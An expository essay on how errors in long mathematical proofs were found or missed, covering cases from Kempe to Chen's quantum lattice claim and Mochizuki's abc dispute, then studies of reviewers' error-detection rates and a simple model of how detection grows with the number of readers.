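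The number theorist Harald Helfgott spent months working through Babai's proof because he had agreed to explain it at the Bourbaki seminar in Paris, where speakers present other people's recent work in detail. He found that Babai had underestimated the running time of a recursive routine. On 4 January 2017 Babai announced the error and withdrew his claim that the algorithm ran in quasipolynomial time. The algorithm still gave correct answers, and he could still prove a slower running time that was better than any known before. Five days later he announced that he had replaced the faulty recursive call and restored the original claim. Helfgott checked the repair and gave his talk on 14 January.

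The paper had been public for about thirteen months by then. Many experts had attended Babai's lectures or read parts of it, but nobody found the error until someone had to explain all of it.

### Chen's ninth step

Many encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers rely on a problem called learning with errors. Someone chooses a secret list of numbers s and publishes a table of numbers A and the value of As + e, where e is a list of small random errors and all arithmetic is modulo some number q. The problem is to recover s, which school algebra could do if there were no errors. On 10 April 2024, *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024) claimed that a quantum computer could solve the problem quickly whenever q is large enough compared with the errors. The claimed algorithm did not cover the main schemes in use, but cryptographers worried that an improved version might.

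Chen's algorithm repeats a nine-step quantum procedure. Each run is supposed to produce one linear equation about the secret, and enough equations determine it. The paper runs to about 60 pages and combines lattice theory with unfamiliar quantum techniques. A week later, Aaronson (2024) wrote in *That IACR preprint* that he had asked the leading experts on quantum algorithms for lattices, and none was ready to give a verdict. He offered his blog's comment section as a meeting place. One commenter, Hans Heum, had already set up a chat group to connect lattice specialists with quantum specialists, and 400 people joined in two days.

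Readers who did not follow the quantum part could still test the numbers. Nigel Smart began *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE* by saying he was no expert in quantum algorithms. He tried to find actual values that met Chen's conditions, failed, and wrote to Chen. By 17 April the two of them had two ways of relaxing the conditions. Smart then calculated that the attack would still not work against the standard schemes he had looked at, partly because it needed far more data than those schemes reveal.

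Shmueli, in *A Note on Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, proved that one of Chen's choices was impossible. Chen wanted a list of whole numbers, none larger than log n, no two of which shared a prime factor. He allowed the length of the list to grow in proportion to log n. But each number on such a list, apart from 1, needs a prime factor of its own, and there are too few primes for a list that long. Only 25 primes are smaller than 100, for example, so a list of numbers up to 100 can have at most 25 entries besides 1. Shmueli noted that the objection applied only to the current version of the paper and that a shorter list might be enough. Chen replied on his website that the objection was not a real problem for the algorithm.

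The fatal error was in step 9, where Chen extends the range of a stored number so that each term in the quantum state becomes several evenly spaced terms. This is valid only if the state has a certain repeating pattern. Chen knew the condition was crucial and gave two separate arguments that it held, but both were mistaken.

Counting the terms shows that something is wrong. Suppose the numbers on Chen's list are 3, 5 and 7. Before the extension, the state has 3 × 5 × 7 = 105 terms. The extension should multiply the number of terms by 5 × 7 = 35, giving 3,675, but Chen's expression still has 105.

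Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick each found the error on 18 April, eight days after Chen posted the paper. Chen added a note the same day to thank them and say that he did not know how to fix it. A reader could find the flaw from just the few lines around the extension. Chen had simulated a tiny example on an ordinary computer and published pictures of the quantum states, but they covered only steps 1 to 8.

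### Later attempts on the same problem

In 2025 Zhang claimed to have replaced the faulty step. Apon (2025), in *So about that Quantum Lattice Thing*, objected that the first version of the replacement required knowing the answer to compute it, and that a later version rested on a misunderstanding of basic quantum mechanics. A December version of Zhang (2025), *Exact Coset Sampling for Quantum Lattice Algorithms*, makes the result conditional on an explicit assumption about the state that the earlier steps produce. Zhang leaves it to others to show that Chen's procedure fully satisfies this assumption. Wiles's long manuscript also relied on a hypothesis, but he and Taylor released a proof of it the same day.

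On 3 August 2026, Simon (2026) made a stronger claim in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem*. The paper described a fast algorithm for a quantum problem whose solution would also break learning with errors. Experts took it seriously because Daniel Simon's work in the 1990s had led to the best-known quantum algorithm, Peter Shor's method for factoring. The security consultant Marin Ivezic expected the checking to take months and followed it day by day in *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026).

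Several specialists, including Daniel Apon and Elena Kirshanova, worked through the draft with Simon in a chat group. By 9 August they had confirmed that the proof of Lemma 3 had a gap. Somebody also noticed that Simon had replaced a quantity that could be negative with one that could not in Lemma 4. The algorithm would return the wrong answer if a certain ratio came close to −1, and the substitution ruled out that case without justification. Kirshanova reported that an AI-assisted analysis had also pointed to a possible error in Lemma 4. Simon defended Lemma 3 in a revised draft on 11 August, and Apon replied that night with a one-page counterexample.

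These flaws were in the proof, so the algorithm itself might still have worked. On 15 August, *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP* (Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry, 2026) showed that it could not. Each piece of input is labelled with a long random number. Simon's algorithm behaves almost identically if it is given only the leading third of each label's digits. Gupte and colleagues proved that no algorithm of the same general design can extract even one digit of the secret from so little information with much better odds than a coin toss. Their result therefore applies however Simon repairs his lemmas. They also published a version in Lean. Simon has not withdrawn the paper. According to Ivezic, he added a note about their result in October and posted another revision.

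### What the five cases have in common

Nobody counted the readers in any of the five cases, so the table gives the number who are on record as having taken part in the checking. That number is probably too low in every case except Wiles's.

| Claim | Length | Serious readers on record | Time to the flaw | How readers found it | Repaired? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiles, Fermat's Last Theorem, 1993 | 200 pages | About 7 | About 3 months | Questions to the author | Yes, by another route, after a year |
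| Nelson, arithmetic is inconsistent, 2011 | Outline of an unfinished book | At least 2 | Less than a week | Step check on a reconstructed argument | No |
| Babai, graph isomorphism, 2015 | Over 80 pages | At least 1 for the whole paper | About 13 months | Step check while preparing a talk | Yes, within days |
| Blum, P ≠ NP, 2017 | 38 pages | A few | Days | Proves-too-much test | No |
| Chen, learning with errors, 2024 | About 60 pages | At least 4, and a chat group of 400 | 8 days | Step check | Parameters yes, step 9 no |

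Longer papers did not always take longer to check. Babai's paper was less than half as long as Wiles's, but its flaw took four times as long to find. The reader's purpose seems to have mattered more. Katz and Helfgott had both taken on a duty to understand every line, while Blum's critics only needed to understand his method well enough to try it on another function.

In each case, one or two people found the error. It is unclear how much, if at all, the other 400 members of the chat group helped Wu and Vidick find Chen's. A large audience may help mainly by making it more likely that the right specialist is among the readers. Twice, two people found the same error independently within days, which suggests that any of several specialists could have found it once they read the relevant page. How to get specialists to read that page remains an open question. These papers were famous enough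 to attract them, although in Babai's case it took more than a year.

All five authors also answered objections and conceded. Their answers made the checking much faster, because a reader who suspects a gap often cannot tell whether it is real until the author tries to fill it. Their concessions let outsiders treat the matter as closed without following the mathematics. Deolalikar never conceded. With Simon's algorithm, outsiders have to rely on the refutation itself, although the Lean version lets them leave much of the checking to a computer.

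### Why the remembered cases are mostly fast ones

These cases are a poor guide to how quickly collective checking usually finds flaws. People remember a flaw found in eight days partly because it was found so quickly, while the authors and the public were still paying attention. If specialists find the flaws in ten faulty proofs within a few months, a list of quick discoveries will contain those ten whether there are no other faulty proofs in print or a thousand. Some errors have gone unnoticed for decades.

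Recent cases are skewed further toward quick discoveries. Every known flaw in a 2024 paper was found in under three years, because flaws that take longer to find haven't been found yet. The average time to discovery will therefore look short even if most flaws take much longer.

People also forget some of the flaws that were found fastest. When a commenter asked Aaronson whether anyone had previously made a plausible claim to solve such lattice problems with a quantum computer, he could not think of one. Other commenters reminded him that Lior Eldar and Peter Shor had made such a claim in 2016, which Aaronson had discussed on his own blog, and that Oded Regev had pointed out the mistake within a day or so. People seem most likely to remember a flawed proof if it stands long enough to make news but someone finds the flaw before they lose interest.

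Some papers get more attention than others from the start. Aaronson mentioned that he receives supposed proofs of P = NP every day, and he distinguished Chen's paper from them as a serious effort by a serious researcher. Experts made the same kind of judgment about Wiles, Babai and Simon before checking anything. The speeds in the table therefore apply to papers that experts had already judged serious, with conclusions important enough for specialists to put aside their own work.

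## Flaws that went unseen for years and disputes that never closed

Specialists have refuted some faulty proofs within days or months, but others have lasted far longer. Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years, and a paper by Voevodsky and a colleague for more than twenty. The classification of finite simple groups lacked a large part of its proof for about two decades after its announcement. Mathematicians have argued about Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture since 2012.

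### The case Kempe missed

Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours. Kempe set one such country aside, assumed the others were already coloured with four colours, and tried to free one of the four for the country he had set aside.

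Kempe did this by swapping colours along chains. He started from a red country, took every country that can be reached from it through red and green countries only, and exchanged the two colours, which keeps the colouring valid. This method works if the missing country has four neighbours or fewer. The hard case has five neighbours that use all four colours, for example red, blue, red, green and yellow in order around the gap. Kempe wanted to turn the first red neighbour green and the second one yellow, which would leave red free for the missing country.

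A chain of blue and yellow countries protects the first swap by acting as a fence that stops the first red neighbour's chain from reaching the green neighbour. A blue and green fence protects the second swap in the same way. Kempe missed the case in which the two fences cross at a blue country. Either swap is still safe alone, but doing both can fail because one swap can recolour part of the other's fence and open a gap in it. In 1890 Percy Heawood published a map of 25 countries on which this happens. Four colours are enough for Heawood's map, so it refuted Kempe's proof but not the theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved with a computer in 1976.

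Kempe's paper did have readers, including a journal editor who added a note to it and the physicist Peter Guthrie Tait, who soon published proofs of his own that also failed. But they read Kempe's proof as the solution to a puzzle. In 1887 a headmaster set the theorem as a challenge for his school and limited answers to a page of writing and a page of diagrams. Hardly anyone needed the theorem to prove anything else, so nobody found the error the way Greiffenhagen's editors described, by trying to use the result.

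### Voevodsky's two errors

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, and Mikhail Kapranov claimed in a 1991 paper that a certain algebraic structure can record everything about a space that survives continuous deformation. In 1998 Carlos Simpson argued that structures of this kind cannot do so even for an ordinary sphere, but he did not say which step of the earlier paper was wrong. Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply.

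Voevodsky went on believing the result until the autumn of 2013. In an account he gave in 2014 at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, he said this was partly because Simpson had not located the mistake, so the error could have been in either paper. He also said that he and Kapranov had strong reputations by then, so nobody challenged them, although other mathematicians stopped using the result. The case is close to what debate researchers call an obfuscated argument, in which the conclusion is known to be false but neither side can find the bad step.

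The second error worried Voevodsky more. It was in a paper from the early 1990s on which he built much of his later work. Several groups studied the paper in seminars and used it. Voevodsky discovered the error only when he lectured on the paper in 1999 and 2000, while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. The proof of a key lemma was wrong and the lemma could not be saved, but a weaker one turned out to be enough. He concluded that a technical argument by a trusted author, if it resembles arguments known to be correct, "is hardly ever checked in detail".

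This is only Voevodsky's account of his own mistakes, but the seminars are still evidence against the idea that more readers mean fewer errors. As with Babai's algorithm, someone found the flaw when one person had to explain the whole argument to another. Voevodsky spent much of the rest of his career on proof assistants.

### A theorem with a part missing

Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are for whole numbers. The classification sorts them into several infinite families and 26 exceptions. Its proof takes up more than 10,000 pages in some 500 papers by about a hundred authors. Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated the work, announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete.

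The proof of the classification of finite simple groups was incomplete. Geoffrey Mason was responsible for the quasithin groups, which are in a technical sense too small for the general methods, but his manuscript of about 800 pages was unfinished and unpublished. Jean-Pierre Serre recalled in an interview that specialists he asked about this gap told him it was not a gap, only something nobody had written up. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with two volumes of more than 1,200 pages. Aschbacher admitted that year that a decade earlier he had often called the classification a theorem while knowing that, formally, it was not one. In 2008 Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon dealt with another, much smaller omission.

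A referee could have checked any of the finished papers perfectly without learning that another was missing. Someone could notice the gap only by knowing which papers the whole proof needed and whether each existed. In *A Group Theory of Group Theory* (2012), the historian Alma Steingart argued that a small community held much of this knowledge and never fully wrote it down, so the proof could in effect be "uninvented" as its members retired or died. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Solomon had begun a second, unified proof partly for this reason, and a formal proof in 2026 has reduced the danger further.

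### Mochizuki's new language

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a number theorist at Kyoto University, released four papers in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture. It concerns positive whole numbers with a + b = c that have no prime factor in common, and it compares c with the product of the different primes that divide any of the three. For 5 + 16 = 21 the product is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, but for 5 + 27 = 32 it is only 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. According to Quanta Magazine's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture* (2018), the product is smaller than c in only seven of the 3,044 triples with a and b up to 100. The conjecture says that for any exponent greater than 1, only finitely many triples have a c larger than the product raised to that exponent.

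The papers ran to more than 500 pages and relied on about 500 pages of Mochizuki's earlier work. He called the theory inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT, and it used many objects he had defined himself, such as Hodge theaters, Frobenioids and prime strips. Readers found pages of definitions followed by long theorems, with proofs that consisted of little more than a claim that the theorems followed from the definitions. By November some had lost patience. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, wrote that people who claim a proof are responsible for convincing others, and that others have no duty to try to understand it.

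Supporters organised workshops in Kyoto, Beijing and Oxford. The organisers of a second Kyoto meeting, in July 2016, called it "fruitful and rewarding" in RIMS's *Brief report on Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory Summit 2016*. Brian Conrad of Stanford, who had attended the Oxford workshop, wrote that a fog seemed to descend on the audience there whenever a speaker tried to explain the key ideas.

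Within days of Conrad's post, three mathematicians wrote to him separately. Each had followed the papers up to the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third and got stuck there. One was Peter Scholze, who had reached that point soon after the papers came out. He had kept fairly quiet because he thought others might see something he had missed, or would reach the same conclusion. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago remarked that mathematicians hesitated to allege a problem because they could not point to a definite error. Several partial experts had independently found the weak point, as happened with Nelson's and Chen's proofs, but most did not know about one another. Scholze identified the weak point publicly only in December 2017, after a rumour that a journal had accepted the papers.

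### The disputed identification

In March 2018 Scholze and Jakob Stix, an expert in Mochizuki's field, spent five days in Kyoto with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Their disagreement is easier to understand if we replace the real quantities with simple ones.

Mochizuki attaches to each triple a curve with a certain size h, and wants an upper limit on h. If he could show that h and 4h differ by at most some constant C, then 3h would be at most C, which would limit h. To get such a comparison, he takes two copies of ordinary arithmetic and glues them so that an object of size 4h in the first corresponds to an object of size h in the second. Like raising numbers to the fourth power, the gluing preserves multiplication but not addition, since 1 + 1 = 2 but 1⁴ + 1⁴ is not 2⁴. Theorem 3.11 is meant to describe the first object in terms that also make sense in the second copy, with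 some blurring that Mochizuki calls indeterminacies. In Corollary 3.12, he then infers the inequality that limits h.

Each copy of arithmetic has its own copy of the real numbers for measuring sizes. In *Why abc is still a conjecture*, Scholze and Stix objected that sizes from different copies can't be compared until it is fixed how one copy of the real numbers converts into another. If the conversion is one to one, the glued objects still have sizes 4h and h, and gluing them does not constrain h. If it is four to one, the glued objects agree in size, but the factor of 4 is gone and h is being compared with itself. In the actual argument the factors are j², where j runs from 1 to about half of a chosen prime number ℓ. Scholze and Stix drew six copies of the real numbers in a ring and found that the conversions along its two sides disagree by j². If the conversions are made consistent, the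 factors drop out, and the inequality means only that a quantity that cannot be negative is at least about zero.

On the last day, Mochizuki told Scholze and Stix that the blurring makes the ring consistent. They answered that the blurring would then have to be as large as ℓ², which would make the inequality useless.

To get this far they had simplified the theory drastically by treating copies of the same object as one object, and Mochizuki rejects the objection for this reason. Mochizuki (2019), in *Report on Discussions, Held During the Period March 15*, gives an example with two positive numbers, A and B, defined so that 2B = A. Suppose someone proves that −2B ≤ −2A + 1. Replacing 2B by A gives −A ≤ −2A + 1, so A is at most 1. A critic who insists that A and B are the same number will conclude from 2B = A that both are zero and announce a contradiction, but the contradiction comes from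 the critic's own assumption. In Mochizuki's theory, you have to forget where certain objects came from after the gluing, and the labels that keep copies apart record this.

The example shows that such an identification can make a valid argument fail. It does not show that Mochizuki's argument is valid, because it assumes the inequality on which the argument depends, −2B ≤ −2A + 1. That inequality represents Theorem 3.11, which neither side calls false. Scholze and Stix say that the theorem becomes trivial once identical copies are identified, and they could not see how anything as strong as Corollary 3.12 would follow from it.

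The two sides also give different accounts of what they agreed on in Kyoto. Scholze and Stix write that Mochizuki accepted some of the simplifications but could not convince them that the others were wrong. Mochizuki writes that he sometimes told them they could consider a modified version, though it might not preserve the theory's content, and that they took this as an assurance that it would.

### Publication in 2021 and the Lean projects of 2026

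*Essential Logical Structure of Inter-universal Teichmuller Theory* records that the journal of Mochizuki's own institute accepted the papers on 5 February 2020. The journal published them in 2021. Mochizuki was its editor-in-chief, although editors normally take no part in decisions on their own work. Scholze said his judgment had not changed. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia who has followed the dispute on his blog, reported in *Why the Szpiro Conjecture is Still a Conjecture* that he had heard the editors knew of the objections and did not plan to disclose how they had weighed them. If so, the referees may have had a good answer to Scholze, but nobody else could check it.

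Joshi (2025) argues in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* that Mochizuki's proof is incomplete but that Joshi's own papers supply a sound version of the theory. In 2023 the entrepreneur Nobuo Kawakami announced a $1 million prize for a peer-reviewed paper showing an essential flaw in IUT.

The most careful outside examination so far comes from Project LANA (2026), a group of slightly more than ten people that aims to check the disputed step in Lean. Its five core members include Hoshi, who argued Mochizuki's side in Kyoto, and Kiran Kedlaya, who said in 2018 that Scholze and Stix had found a way the argument could not work. In February 2026, after a year of intensive meetings, the group reduced its difficulty to one equation between two ways of matching one copy of the real numbers with another. One comes directly from the curve, and the other from Mochizuki's reconstruction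 procedure, which depends on a choice made during it. The proof needs some choice for which the two agree. The group believes that Corollary 3.12, and with it the abc conjecture, would follow if such a choice exists. It said in its interim report in July that it had no proof of this.

Project LANA agrees with Scholze and Stix that their ring of real numbers is inconsistent, and that repairing it would mean giving up too much. But it does not think this refutes Mochizuki, because on its reading he compares two sizes within one copy of arithmetic and never needs the ring. The group gives no verdict on the theory. Many members, though not all, think the original paper contains no proof that anyone could formalise. In *Various and Sundry*, Woit drew a firmer conclusion from the group's report, that it had found a precise gap exactly where Scholze and Stix said there was a problem.

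Mochizuki has his own formalisation project. *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026) describes its five stages, with his group early in the first, and presents Lean mainly as a way to communicate a logic that he considers simple. He says that his outline code for the last part of the disputed step records its logic in a way that nobody can deny. Project LANA, which discussed such code with him, replies that it still contains many black boxes and does not get past the obstacle. Lean's kernel can confirm that a conclusion follows from what the black boxes assume, but someone still has to prove those assumptions.

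On 7 December 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and a colleague had proved the abc conjecture with heavy use of the AI model Claude. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reports that they had released only formal statements of their results, with placeholders for the proofs. Their proof would settle whether the conjecture is true but not whether Mochizuki had proved it, just as Appel and Haken's proof of the four colour theorem did not repair Kempe's.

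### Why finding the step did not end the argument

Simpson could say that a result was false but not where its proof failed. For Corollary 3.12, Scholze and Stix could only say where the proof failed. Locating the faulty step was enough for Chen, who conceded within a day, but it did not settle the dispute over Corollary 3.12. The proof of that corollary is only nine pages long, but a reader needs hundreds of other pages to know what its terms mean.

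The two sides also had no judge they would both accept. The journal reached its verdict in private, and Mochizuki thinks the best-known critics misunderstood the theory. In Kyoto, four capable people spent five days narrowing the dispute, much as AI debaters are meant to, but most number theorists still could not decide it for themselves, though Scholze thought others in the field could have followed the discussion.

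The time needed to become a judge of the proof probably affected who became one. Mochizuki says that real progress in understanding IUT usually takes months of discussion. People who suspect that the proof is wrong have little reason to spend those months on it, so those who finish are likely to be sympathetic already. In 2018 Ivan Fesenko, a supporter, counted between 12 and 18 mathematicians who had studied the proof in depth and believed it. Conrad noted that only people close to Mochizuki had vouched for it. If both are right, Fesenko's count is weak evidence that the proof is correct. Mochizuki himself describes a related problem. He says nobody will study the papers seriously without some confidence that they are correct, but he thinks nobody can understand their logic rigorously without studying them.

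Scholze and Stix never agreed with Mochizuki on a shorter version of the argument to debate. They wrote one, but he said that it was no longer his theory. Some of his key terms are also unclear. For instance, he writes that two prime strips are "linked", but Project LANA points out that if this only means that some isomorphism between them exists, it is trivially true of any two prime strips. The group devised a simplified object that it calls a basic prime strip, and Mochizuki now uses the same name in his own account, so they share more vocabulary than Scholze and Stix did with him in 2018.

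### Conditions under which checking stalls

These cases suggest four conditions that can stall collective checking, although cases chosen because checking failed cannot show how often each condition does harm.

| Condition | Main case | How it delayed the checkers | A case that went differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| No readers with a reason to look for errors | Kempe | People treated the problem as solved | Babai's error surfaced once Helfgott had to explain the proof |
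| Trust in the author | Voevodsky | Readers used the results without testing each step | Katz questioned Wiles line by line |
| Private language | Mochizuki | Outsiders could not judge even a single disputed step | De Branges's proof, confirmed within months |
| Knowledge spread across a group | Finite simple groups | Nobody was responsible for the missing part | Readers of Deolalikar's draft pooled what they knew |

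Mathematicians took Wiles and Mochizuki seriously because of their earlier work, and without that trust fewer people would have opened their papers. But trust does harm when it leads people to accept a paper without reading it.

The best example of readers successfully checking a proof in an unfamiliar framework is Louis de Branges's work on the Bieberbach conjecture, a famous problem about functions of complex numbers. In 1984 he claimed to have proved it in a book manuscript of several hundred pages. He used a framework of his own, and some of his earlier claims had been wrong. A seminar in Leningrad worked through the proof with him for several weeks, confirmed it, and extracted a short version in standard terms that other specialists could check. No one has yet done this for Corollary 3.12. A dispute can also close without the author conceding. Deolalikar never withdrew his claim, but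 his critics stated their objections in terms that other complexity theorists already used, and the field soon regarded the matter as closed.

Long proofs often have to be divided among specialists, and Wiles's editor did this successfully with six reviewers. He had a complete manuscript, so every page had a reader, whereas the group theorists were dividing a proof they were still writing. Even when every part has a reader, the review can fail to reach a verdict. The referees of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture ran out of energy before they could certify all of it.

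## How often expert readers catch errors, and how detection adds up across readers

Historical cases cannot give a detection rate, but an experimenter can measure one by giving many people the same flawed text and counting how many notice the flaws. Medical journals have done this with hundreds of reviewers. Studies of mathematicians are smaller and mostly use proofs that fit on half a page.

### Mathematicians reading short proofs

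In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) gave eight undergraduates four short arguments, each claiming to prove that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n. At first, the students did no better than chance at telling which were proofs. In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) gave the same arguments to eight research mathematicians, followed by up to four harder ones from number theory. None of the mathematicians specialised in number theory.

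Weber counted 225 occasions on which a mathematician had to judge an assertion. The mathematicians accepted 122 at once, rejected 20 and could not decide about 6. They accepted the other 77 after some thought, but in only 15 of those cases did they work out what amounted to a proof. In 33 they relied on an informal reason, and in 19 on examples. One mathematician had to judge whether 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 on division by 8 whenever a is even, tried a = 2, got 10, and accepted the claim. The claim is true, but a false one could have passed the same test.

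Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, tracked the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students as they judged six short proofs, three of which contained a clear mistake. One flawed proof claimed to show that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. It assumed that every number with remainder 1 has a prime factor with remainder 1, which is false for 9, whose only prime factor is 3. All 12 mathematicians rejected all three flawed proofs, while the students accepted them in 28 of 54 judgments. The mathematicians could still miss such flaws occasionally, because even if their 36 judgments were independent, readers who missed 8 per cent of such flaws would get a perfect score about one time in twenty.

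The two groups took about the same time. The mathematicians moved their eyes between lines about 50 per cent more often, mostly back and forth between neighbouring lines, which is a good way to find local flaws. In the one proof Inglis and Alcock analysed in detail, the mathematicians did this especially where the second line needed a reason the proof did not state.

In a large survey, 92 per cent of mathematicians agreed that they often skim a proof in a respected journal for its main ideas before reading it line by line. But eye-tracking showed no initial skim, even for one mathematician who said afterwards that she normally did this. The proofs may have been too short to need skimming, so Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, repeated the test with whole research papers and again found no evidence of it. Referees' accounts of how they check papers may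 therefore be unreliable too. However, Weber heard seven of his eight mathematicians identify the method of proof and its assumptions before they checked individual lines, so they may take in the structure without skimming ahead.

### Disagreement about what counts as a flaw

On the three proofs without a clear mistake, Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians split 7 to 5, 5 to 7 and 6 to 6. Some objections were about style and others were mathematical, such as the complaint that a calculus proof did not make clear which definition of the exponential function it used.

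Weber's mathematicians disagreed most about an argument that goes straight from n × n = 3x to "3 divides n". The step is valid because a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors, a theorem all eight knew. Five had no doubt that the step was true but still rejected the argument, with reservations, because they did not know whether a student at that stage could take the theorem for granted.

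Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 mathematicians whether one calculus proof was valid. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and those who accepted the proof usually still accepted it after reading an objection that other mathematicians had raised. If they had merely overlooked the problem, one would expect the objection to change their minds. Inglis and colleagues concluded that mathematicians have no single standard of validity. Giaquinto (2016), in *Mathematical proof*, replied that the data do not support such a striking conclusion.

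Later evidence favours a narrower reading. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians and found a strong consensus on the ordinary ones. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but they regarded both as atypical and knew that colleagues might judge them differently. Experts seem to agree about clear errors and conventional proofs but to disagree about unusual methods and omitted steps, and long research papers omit many steps.

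### Planted errors in medical papers

Reviewers of medical papers miss most planted errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed a trial with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. The researchers sent each reviewer three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors planted in it. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper. On average they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30 per cent.

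Training did little to help reviewers find errors. Soon after training, the two trained groups found about three major errors and the untrained group about two, but the difference had disappeared six months later. In a review, Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, estimates that training helps each reviewer find about half an extra error. The estimate relies on one trial, and Cochrane rates the evidence as low-certainty.

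In an earlier trial, *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Godlee and colleagues sent an altered version of an accepted paper to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. They found no more when the researchers hid the authors' names or asked reviewers to sign their reports.

It is less clear whether reviewers are worse at catching structural flaws. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites a test in which 68 per cent of reviewers of a fictitious manuscript did not notice that its results failed to support its conclusions. Noticing this requires comparing two parts of the paper. But in a smaller test, 14 of 16 reviewers noticed a wrong conclusion and only 8 noticed a problem with the randomisation, so the difficulty probably depends on the error.

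These rates do not apply directly to mathematics. A medical reviewer who has found one fatal error may see no reason to list the other eight, and a mathematician can often check a step conclusively. But the trials do show that a competent reader can miss a serious error that other readers of the same text find, so additional readers can help.

### What more readers add

Suppose each reader has probability p of spotting a particular flaw, independently of the others. All k readers miss it with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.25, a little below the average in the BMJ trial, eight readers all miss the flaw with probability 0.75⁸, or about 0.10, so at least one finds it about 90 per cent of the time.

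This assumes that every flaw is equally hard to spot. Suppose instead that none of the readers can spot 30 per cent of flaws, perhaps because they share the same training. If the average p is still 0.25, each reader must find each remaining flaw with probability 0.25 / 0.7, or about 0.36. The probability that at least one of eight readers finds a given flaw is then 0.7 × (1 − 0.64⁸), or about 0.68.

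| Readers | Chance of detection if all flaws are equally hard | Chance if 30 per cent are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 0.99 | Just under 0.70 |

The two columns would be hard to tell apart in an experiment that tested readers only singly or in pairs. With eight readers, the difference is large. Going from eight to sixteen readers adds only two percentage points in the right-hand column, while one extra reader who can see half of the invisible flaws would add fifteen.

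Variation among readers is much less of a problem. In the first BMJ paper, the number of major errors each reviewer found had a standard deviation of 1.9. It would have been about 1.4 if all reviewers had the same independent chance of finding each error, so some were probably much more thorough than others. If an editor picks readers at random, this variation doesn't change the formula, because p is already an average over careful and careless readers.

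Readers with different strengths can find more flaws together than equally able generalists. Imagine that half of a paper's flaws are in logic and half in physics, and that a specialist finds half of the flaws in their own field and none in the other, or a quarter of the total. Eight logicians will find almost every flaw in logic, about 50 per cent of the total. Four logicians and four physicists will find about 94 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for eight generalists who also find a quarter each. None of these specialists would find a flaw that requires knowledge of both fields to detect, such as the double meaning in Deolalikar's draft.

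Shared blind spots also make approval weaker evidence that a paper is correct. Lamport roughly estimated that a third of papers contain an incorrect proof or theorem. If each of those papers has one flaw, approval by eight independent readers lowers the chance that a paper is flawed from 33 per cent to about 5 per cent. If none of the readers can see 30 per cent of flaws, the chance falls only to about 14 per cent. AI checkers built from similar models could have the same problem.

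An author's reputation may cause shared blind spots, because every reader sees the same name. In three experiments, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009) found that students and researchers sometimes rated an argument as more persuasive when it carried an expert mathematician's name. They proposed that the name matters only when readers are already uncertain about the argument. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* describes nine mathematicians who evaluated identical arguments differently depending on whether the supposed author was a mathematician or a student. Voevodsky blamed his own reputation for his errors going undetected. But Godlee's reviewers did not find more errors when they didn't know who the authors were, so removing the names may not be enough.

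More readers also raise more false alarms. If each reader wrongly objects to a correct proof 5 per cent of the time, eight readers will raise at least one false objection to about a third of correct proofs. The disagreements over omitted steps suggest that each reader's rate could be higher. Somebody then has to decide which objections are right, and the formula doesn't account for that work.

### Estimating the flaws nobody found

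A method called capture-recapture can estimate how many flaws two readers both missed. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a later catch. Software engineers have used it to estimate how many faults remain in a program after several people have inspected it.

Suppose one reader finds 6 flaws and another finds 8, with 4 in common. The second reader has found two-thirds of the first reader's flaws. If the second reader is equally good at finding the rest, 8 is two-thirds of the total, so there are 12 flaws. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 6 × 8 / 4. Together the readers have found 6 + 8 − 4 = 10 flaws, so about 2 remain.

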